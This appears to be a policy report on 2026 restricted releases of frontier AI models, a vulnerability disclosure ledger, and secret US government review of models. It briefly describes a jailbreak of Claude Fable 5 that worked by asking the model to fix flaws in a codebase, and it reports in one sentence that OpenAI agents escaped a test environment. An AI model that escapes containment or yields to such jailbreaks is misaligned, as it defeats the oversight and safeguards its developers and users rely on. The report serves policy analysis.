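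Five years is probably long enough to investigate a redaction that protected an unpatched software flaw or a commercial secret, because both usually lose their value sooner. It may be too short for biology. A company could withhold a finding about a pathogen in 2026 and delete the text in 2031, while the model is still in use and the finding still dangerous. If an official or a court later doubted that the redaction had been necessary, the evidence might no longer exist. SB 1047 would have tied how long the safety protocol had to be kept to how long the model was available, and Illinois has done the same for audit reports.

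## Models released only to selected users in 2026

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model to selected customers, but does not require it to name them. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced three restricted releases within ten days, and in each case the company chose the recipients. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for security work, to the most thoroughly vetted members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It also offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to approved business customers.

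### What the companies disclosed at launch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company worried most about the model's ability to exploit flaws, that is, to turn them into working attacks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call this ability one of the main reasons for the limited release.

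The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic backed its warning with concrete findings, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared the model with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, so these exploits were not complete attacks on a Firefox user.

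OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber for a different reason. It had trained the model to refuse fewer security requests, while ordinary GPT-5.4 stayed available to the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) summarized the announcement as a claim that the model was too dangerous for general release, which doesn't distinguish between a model with a rare ability and one with relaxed refusals. A company that restricts a rare ability should be able to show test results for it, while one that relaxes refusals mainly needs to explain how it vets users.

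The concern about GPT-Rosalind was that a model able to help a drug company plan experiments could also help someone misuse biology. OpenAI asked that applicants do legitimate research with a public benefit, have safety oversight, and securely control which staff used the model.

| At launch | Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 14 | GPT-Rosalind, April 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for restriction | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Fewer refusals of security requests | Possible misuse of help with biology |
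| Eligibility | Builders and maintainers of critical software; open-source maintainers could apply. Detailed criteria not disclosed | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. How OpenAI weighed applications not disclosed | Qualified business customers in the United States that met the requirements above. How OpenAI weighed applications not disclosed |
| Recipients | 11 outside partners named; more than 40 others not named | A target of thousands of people and hundreds of teams for the whole programme. Number with this model not disclosed | A few customers named, including Amgen and Moderna. Total not disclosed |
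| Conditions of use | Defensive work; sharing lessons where possible; a published price once free credits ran out. Security requirements not disclosed | OpenAI's usage policies; possible limits where OpenAI could not see how customers used the model | OpenAI's usage policies and safeguards against misuse |
| Appeal against a refusal | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Wider release | Once safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs; no date | Gradual; no date | Gradual; no date |

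The lack of an appeal process is the easiest gap to fill, because a company can explain how to request a second review without revealing anything about software flaws or pathogens. Anthropic's condition for wider release is more useful than no condition, but outsiders could not tell when the company would meet it. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. That same month it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against its most advanced cyber uses. The statement and the release are compatible if Fable 5 simply blocks those uses, but a hospital planning its security budget would have struggled to predict the release from the stated condition.

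### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic named eleven partners at launch: Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the industries the company had previously neglected, such as power, water and healthcare, but does not name the new organisations. The launch list covers 11 of roughly 200 recipients, although Anthropic has mentioned a few others elsewhere and some may have identified themselves.

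The June announcement included a selection criterion, which was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An excluded company can use this criterion to contest its exclusion. A regional hospital was unlikely to qualify, though the firm that makes its records software might.

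Security is a reasonable ground for not naming a small water company that has just received a powerful tool for finding its own weaknesses. But Anthropic could have published how many recipients it had in each industry and country, and how many applicants it turned down, since attackers would learn very little from those totals.

Access has since become more formal. On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. The US government has also intervened in who may use the later models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations only after the government approved.

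### Proving that a withheld report exists

In April, Anthropic could describe very little of what Mythos Preview had found. Carlini and colleagues reported that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the details had to stay private under coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They described a few repaired flaws in full, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and demonstrated more elaborate exploits on old Linux flaws that were already public. For many of the other flaws Mythos Preview had found, they published a general description and a cryptographic hash.

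A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Working backwards from the string to the file is impractical. Anthropic used a standard function called SHA-3, and its public dashboard now applies the method to flaws in open-source software:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents, which include the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings.
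2. It runs the document through SHA-3, which produces a string of 128 characters.
3. It publishes the string in a public ledger and keeps the document private.
4. It sends a report to the people who maintain the software. The ledger then shows the severity and the date of discovery, but still not the name of the project.
5. When the disclosure period ends, normally after a patch or a deadline, Anthropic releases the original document.
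6. Anyone can download the document, run it through SHA-3 and compare the result with the string in the ledger.

A match proves that this exact text existed when the string became public. Anthropic could not have waited for somebody else to announce the flaw and then claimed to have found it first, or quietly revised its description later. The proof depends on nobody being able to write two documents with the same hash. For the version of SHA-3 in the April post, the best general method would need about 2^112 attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

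The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the hash (Anthropic, 2026). An outsider who wants independent proof of the date needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved at the time. Anthropic also publishes another hash with each edition of the dashboard, which helps if outsiders save those hashes too.

The hashed text must also be hard to guess. If an entry contained only a project's name and a severity rating, an attacker could hash every likely combination until one matched. Anthropic's documents contain long technical descriptions, which makes such guessing impractical.

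A match does not show that a flaw is real or serious. Other people have to reproduce the flaw to establish that. Carlini and colleagues concede that the hidden files could even be empty, and an exaggerated report would match its hash just as well as an accurate one. A match also does not show that the ledger is complete, because a company can choose not to commit to a finding it does not want to disclose. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public keeps the hash and the date but does not get the text. The ledger marks such withdrawals, so readers could notice a suspicious number of them.

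Anthropic allowed itself 90 days plus 45 to reveal the document, so its deadline for a flaw reported by the day of the April post was August 20. A withheld biological finding may never have a disclosure date. A developer could still publish a hash of its full test report and show the report only to an independent reviewer, who would confirm that the company had not changed it since. None of the state laws on redaction requires this, though it would cost almost nothing and make it easier to check compliance with the duty to keep the unredacted text.

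### What was found and what was fixed

The November dashboard counts findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models in open-source software, but not the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
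| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, without the same check | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. A patch doesn't protect anyone until users install it.

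In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, Anthropic said that 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, or 14%, had been patched. It explained that most reports were recent and that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. Timing is a weaker explanation in November, but it still applies because Anthropic keeps sending new reports. The two percentages also cover different mixes of severity, so they don't show whether repair got faster or slower.

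Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* found the shortage of patches in May suspicious and criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust it. The ledger has since addressed part of this criticism by letting readers look up named flaws in widely used programs such as OpenSSL, LibreOffice and the Linux kernel, and compare Anthropic's account with advisories from other sources. Readers still can't examine the thousands of flaws whose disclosure periods have not ended.

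In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that the ledger had not changed in nearly three weeks and that ten undisclosed findings were already past Anthropic's 90-day limit. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic's policy also seemed to set two different deadlines. One passage promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, while another said that Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. These deadlines, together with extensions and exceptions, made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a disclosure was late.

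Some of Garrity's complaints are out of date. He noticed that the ledger omitted a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April, but the dashboard's 40th revision, in November, includes it. His point about the clock still matters, because a public deadline only restrains a company if readers can work out when it falls.

The best evidence that the reports are mostly sound comes from the outside firms, which confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms gave the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases, but they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, and rated most of the others high. This severity comparison covers only findings in the ledger. In May, before findings were selected for the ledger, the firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws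 that Claude had rated high or critical and confirmed that only 62% belonged in either category.

The November dashboard also lowered some earlier totals after Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates. The hashes protected the details of the findings, but they also prevented outsiders from checking the count, because two descriptions of the same bug produce hashes that look unrelated.

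Much less is public about the partners' own software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but Anthropic didn't give the total number fixed. Mozilla had the clearest success, finding and fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but the update doesn't include the number fixed. A yearly count of flaws found and fixed by all partners together would show whether restricted access was achieving its purpose, without exposing any individual company.

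### The dispute over companies choosing recipients

Defenders of Anthropic's choice can argue that it could help many people quickly. A few companies maintain software that billions of people use, so when Microsoft repairs Windows, a small clinic benefits without having the model. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without good safeguards. A six-month public application process would have used up much of that time.

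Schneier on Security objected in April that one company, Anthropic, was deciding which infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic has limited staff and expertise and will overlook things, and the people who depend on a hospital system or power grid it overlooks had no part in the decision. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that tiered access rewards large, familiar firms and leaves smaller defenders exposed. It points out that many of the vetted recipients of OpenAI's successor model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, were organisations Anthropic had also picked.

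The worry about market advantage has some basis. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and they got early experience with a tool that most of their smaller competitors could not use. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, and the first three also sell access to its models through their cloud services. Almost any list of important software makers would include these companies, so their presence does not prove anything improper, but it makes the missing information about rejected applicants more important.

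How much the excluded organisations lost depends partly on how good the alternatives were. R Street cites tests by Aisle, a security start-up, in which eight small or inexpensive models all detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised. This is better evidence that a small company can find many of its bugs without Mythos Preview than that restricting the model denied attackers little. Aisle gave its models the relevant piece of code, while Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files to find it. Aisle also tested detection, whereas Anthropic was mainly concerned about exploitation, where the Firefox results suggest a much larger gap between Anthropic's own models.

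Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a product built on its generally available models, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. Most of these customers were businesses fixing their own code, which is faster than persuading a volunteer to do it. The figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether Mythos Preview would have found worse ones.

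Early access for large companies can also put everyone else at risk, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was and people who update slowly remain exposed. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Few attackers can do this while access to such models is restricted. If more could, small organisations with old equipment would be the first to suffer.

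R Street would let the market decide who gets the best models. It argues that a bank can scan its own source code and repair what it finds, while an outside attacker lacks that advantage. This is persuasive for a bank with a large security team, but less so for open-source software, where 629 patches for 5,087 reports suggest that repair, rather than discovery, limits progress. Giving Mythos Preview to thousands more people would send maintainers more reports without giving them more time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its own model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, though money for maintainers may have been scarcer.

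The evidence therefore supports a short period of restricted access, especially for organisations that can repair widely used code, more strongly than it supports letting the developer choose the users for long. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body drawn from companies and the public sector might eventually be the right place for this work. Until such a body exists, a developer could publish its selection criteria and how many applications it rejected, and let someone with no stake in the outcome hear appeals, without delaying the first urgent repairs.

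### Rules for access to biological tools

In January 2026, three months before GPT-Rosalind appeared, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework draws on interviews and a workshop with developers and biosecurity experts. It covers AI trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, such as tools that predict how a virus will behave.

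The framework sorts tools into four levels by how useful they would be for misuse. Developers can release tools at the lowest level to everyone. At the other levels, users must meet a test of legitimacy that gets stricter as the risk rises.

The kind of access also affects how strict the test should be. A model consists of its code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Someone who has the code and weights can run the model without supervision, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never get it back. A skilled user with the code and training data can rebuild the model if they can afford the computing power. A developer keeps control of a model it hosts, so Carter and Butchello would let developers apply the standards of a lower risk level to users who can only send the model requests.

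The framework treats fair access as equally important. Criteria should be transparent, defensible and consistently applied, and researchers doing legitimate work should be able to meet them even if their circumstances are unusual. OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind on its own systems, which is the framework's preferred arrangement, but at launch limited it to business customers in the United States. A public health laboratory in Vietnam could have a stronger claim to access than an American cosmetics company and still be ineligible. Starting in one country makes it easier to verify customers, which may justify a short trial, but location and a business account are poor substitutes for assessing the research.

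### Rules for outside evaluators

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, addresses a different group of selected users, the outside experts who test a developer's models. Its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) starts from the conflict between evaluators, who need close access to do a useful test, and developers, who fear that such access will lead to theft or leaks.

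The framework compares six types of access with seven security risks and gives each combination an indicative severity. Access runs from sending the model questions to inspecting its internal workings, its training data or the computers it runs on. The risks are:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
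- stolen login details
- access that continues when it should have ended

A developer can then choose protections that fit the test, such as giving an evaluator only the access the work requires and ending that access on a fixed date. The framework assigns each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both. This would make it harder for a company to cite vague security concerns to refuse all close inspection, because it would have to name the risk and explain why none of the usual protections was enough.

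For the longer term, Hurel and colleagues recommend common terms and levels of access, shared standards for secure testing, and regular revision as threats change. They consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Developers have an interest in how much access the eventual standard requires, though this does not discredit the proposals. The framework covers only closed models and leaves out access for government regulators. Applying it to Project Glasswing would require extra rules for customers, who use a model for months rather than a single test and have no duty to publish what they find.

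## The unpublished United States review process, June to December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose who received their restricted models. From June, federal officials also had a say. Executive Order 14409, which is public, outlines their review process, but the government has not published the rules for carrying it out.

### What the order set up

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers, with help from other offices. The benchmarking process was to measure the advanced cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order does not describe the framework as classified, which later mattered in a lawsuit.

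A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under nondisclosure and security rules.
3. The developer and the government together select trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
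4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The order's 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If the government used its full 30 days and a three-week preview for partners followed, the public would wait 51 days.

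The benchmarking covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a pathogen would apparently not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

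This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, but agencies keep their existing powers under other laws, including export controls. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore have to consider what the government could do if they refused.

The order lets officials share their benchmark assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so independent experts could in principle check the tests without the public seeing them. Officials alone decide whether to share the assessments.

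### The June directive

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It had to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

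The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic understood from conversations that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

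Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the finding. Asking a model to repair code is ordinary defensive work, but an attacker can use the same answer to learn where the flaws are, so the problem could have been serious even if the request sounded innocent. Officials may also have known something they didn't tell the company. Without a government account, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had overreacted. Anthropic had described the technique in general terms on the day of the order, which suggests that officials could also have given a short public reason without helping attackers much.

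On June 26 the Commerce Department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The public record doesn't show which change satisfied officials or whether they had reconsidered the original finding. A bank that had built Fable 5 into its systems would want to know, because if the original finding was wrong, another mistaken finding could cut off its service just as suddenly.

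Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models, on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Sol was the most capable of the three. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that, at the government's request, the company was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number at around 20 organisations.

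Other accounts described a larger role for the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer, and called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's wording could mean either that it told the government who the customers were or that it asked permission to serve them, which are quite different arrangements.

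TechSpot repeated a report that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), had raised the concerns behind the request. The administration reportedly wanted to give American intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. OpenAI accepted the limits as a quick route to wider release but said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

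The public release followed on July 9, so most customers waited 13 days. That delay is a minor drawback if the preview helped defenders, although nobody has published evidence either way. The lack of criteria is harder to justify, because officials were helping to decide who could use GPT-5.6 before they had finished the framework for those decisions, which wasn't due until August 1.

### A completed framework that stayed private

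On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had completed the framework on time, but declined to describe its contents. The next day officials went over it with companies. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with smaller companies.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies in the process. The White House declined to comment. The order does not require publication, so withholding the framework did not violate it.

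Outsiders had to infer the scope from leaks. Semafor cited a Politico report that the reviews would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. On August 5 The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, which anyone can download. A small developer of such a model could not tell from these reports whether to prepare for a review. Axios also found it unclear which organisations could become trusted partners and whether any foreign government would qualify.

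Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place, as CBS News pointed out in September. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the process "productive". Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Companies have more reason to mention a review that went well than one that ended in a dispute.

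### The federal testing centre stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was already testing AI models and publishing some of its findings. In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and NIST reported findings from the evaluation on its website.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as part of a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public would see. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the reports in a letter to the heads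 of ONCD and OSTP (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The pause may not have been complete or permanent. NIST's page for the centre, which now also uses the name CAISSI, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That assessment may have come before the instruction, or officials may have allowed reports on Chinese models to continue. Anyone with enough computing power can test DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, because their developers offer them for download. Outsiders have far fewer ways to check a closed American model before release, so a government report on one would be more useful to them.

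According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major models before and after release, but they did not provide for public transparency about the tests either. The June instruction ended a voluntary practice, and no law required the government to replace it.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and noting that the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that security tests could contain classified information.

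The argument for secrecy is persuasive for test items and some thresholds. If these were published, developers could train models to fail the tests, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American agencies worried about most. Files on unreleased models are also attractive to thieves, as the Congressional Research Service warned. These are reasons to protect the tests and the companies' submissions, but they are much weaker reasons to hide who decides, how long a decision takes and whether anyone can appeal.

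A column in Semafor offered a different defence, arguing that the science of testing AI is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. It compared the situation to aviation in the 1920s and said that critics who suspected a hidden safety standard were probably looking for something that didn't exist yet. It argued that the process mainly gives the government a head start in understanding new models, which is useful for both cyberattack and defence and worth keeping private. The column conceded that secret methods don't inspire confidence, and noted that regulators don't test cars or approve medicines that way.

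The comparison with aviation supports the government's case less than it seems to, since aircraft became safer partly because investigators published what went wrong and other manufacturers learned from it. If the government's tests are crude, researchers could help improve them, but they would need to know roughly what the tests measure. The crudeness of the tests would be a better reason for not presenting a review as proof of safety than for hiding how the review works.

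The models' value for cyberattack also gives the public a reason to want the rules published. The NSA could use early access to a model to find software flaws for its own operations. The yearly public count under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would not show what part that access played. A published rule on how agencies may use a model during the 30 days would address this without exposing any particular flaw.

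An evolving document can carry a date and a version number. The government had also told reporters that it had completed the framework. The framework could still change, but companies were apparently expected to act on it, and other developers could have planned around a version marked as provisional.

### The critics' case

On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter to President Trump, which 26 other organisations signed. They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right. The signatories asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

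They argued that the government would see the most powerful models first and might limit the public's access to them, so people needed to know the terms on which it could do so. They also said that Congress was considering AI legislation without having seen the administration's approach, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could strengthen their hold on the market and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The last objection was slightly overstated, since smaller companies had reportedly attended the August meeting, but developers that officials hadn't invited still couldn't read the rules.

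The letter was vague about "standards". If the word includes the threshold for a covered frontier model, the request conflicts with the order, which classifies the process for setting that threshold. If it means the factors officials consider, the government could probably publish them safely. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a clearer distinction in The Daily Signal, saying there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

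Some members of Congress were more concerned about the June decisions. On August 3 the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released a letter from five Democratic senators to the administration. They accepted that officials might have responded to real dangers, but objected to standards that nobody could predict. Two of their nine questions went to the heart of the Fable 5 dispute:

- How would officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw the developer can repair, and from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk?
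- Would an affected company receive notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal?

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Congress receives many security reports in that form, and officials could also use it to report an access decision.

The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They mentioned that a Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after Anthropic's June suspension, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. A stronger argument is that a company that could lose its main AI supplier in an evening has good reason to find a second one.

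De Mooy, who poses five questions for the framework, accepts pre-release review in principle but worries that a process built on White House discretion will become permanent. That danger seems real, because developers and their customers have less reason to press for public rules once they have adapted to private approvals.

### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the complete text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Under that law, federal agencies must release records to anyone who requests them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. The group also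 asked for records identifying the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework, as well as the participants, terms and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under the same order.

The group asked for a quick answer because each new model could go through the process before anyone outside had read the rules. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days. On September 1 the group sued all four agencies and asked the court to order them to release the records by September 30.

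According to its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting or refusing access. It did not seek classified information, and it expressly excluded the benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage. In the terms of the first section, it asked for the rule and part of the record, but not the technical findings.

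The complaint also described the harm caused by keeping those rules secret. Excluded companies can't learn why officials left them out, and a court can't easily review an action that nobody can identify. Independent evaluators studying how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July could not tell whether government reviewers were checking for the same failure.

OSTP quickly released a first batch of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, described 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. They confirmed that Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but revealed almost nothing else.

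On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records on legal authority. The separate request for the names of the developers taking part in the framework was dropped. Requesters often give something up to get a faster answer. The narrower request was answered faster, but it was refused.

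### What a Vaughn index reveals

Someone who challenges a document's secrecy in court must argue about a text that only the other side has read. In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, in 1973, a federal appeals court in Washington dealt with this problem by requiring agencies to itemise what they withhold. The resulting list, now called a Vaughn index, describes each record and gives the exemption the agency claims, with a justification. The requester can then dispute individual entries, and a judge who doubts an entry can read the record in private.

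An index is therefore more useful to outsiders than the explanations California requires for redactions in company documents. Both give a ground for secrecy, but a FOIA requester can challenge the government's explanation directly before a judge who can order release.

ONCD answered on October 30 for all four agencies. The government withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages, and claimed that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes ONCD's letter and index, which Protect Democracy has posted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, based on a copy of the letter, reported that the refusal came despite an agreement in September.

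| Withheld record | Length and date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages, July 31, 2026 | 1 (national security), 3 (another law protects the information), 5 (privileged government documents) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 pages, May 24, 2026 | 5 |
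| 28 records identifying trusted partners, all emails to AI developers except one Commerce Department letter | 46 pages, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3, and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The public learned some details even from a complete refusal. The framework is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed tests. Officials were sending companies the names of trusted partners on June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. The government describes these partners as cleared for early access to a covered model, which supports reports that officials approved customers rather than merely receiving a list.

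Nothing in the index matches the request for GOLD EAGLE's terms. The agencies may have found no such record, or companies may have joined without receiving written terms.

### How well the exemptions fit

Exemption 5 fits the draft order best. It covers documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, including legal advice and papers that officials write before reaching a decision. A draft with lawyers' comments plainly qualifies. But the government also presented this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft is nine days older than the signed order, and the agencies listed no final document that explains the legal basis. They may think that a voluntary programme needs little authority, since officials are free to ask companies to cooperate. That is harder to accept because the government used compulsory powers to suspend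 two models in June.

The same exemption fits the framework less well. ONCD cited privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice, though Bot Mutiny's summary does not specify which privilege applied to which record. Internal deliberation normally ends with a decision, and the administration had announced that the framework was complete. Exemption 5 also protects documents within or between agencies, but officials had reviewed the framework with companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to papers that an agency had exchanged with outside groups pursuing their own interests. The presidential privilege can cover final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development that the government had distributed widely among its agencies.

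The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. On a plain reading, it doesn't seem to cover rules that officials wrote or a list of customers. The agencies may be able to show a closer connection in court.

Exemption 4 fits the partner records reasonably well. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. Businesses usually keep such lists private, and publishing one would show attackers which partners had a powerful model. But the government itself decided whether to clear each partner. It could have released the dates of the emails, the number of partners and their industries, and any standard wording about conditions of use. Instead it withheld all 46 pages,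 treating that information as if it were as sensitive as the names.

### From unclassified to a threat to national security

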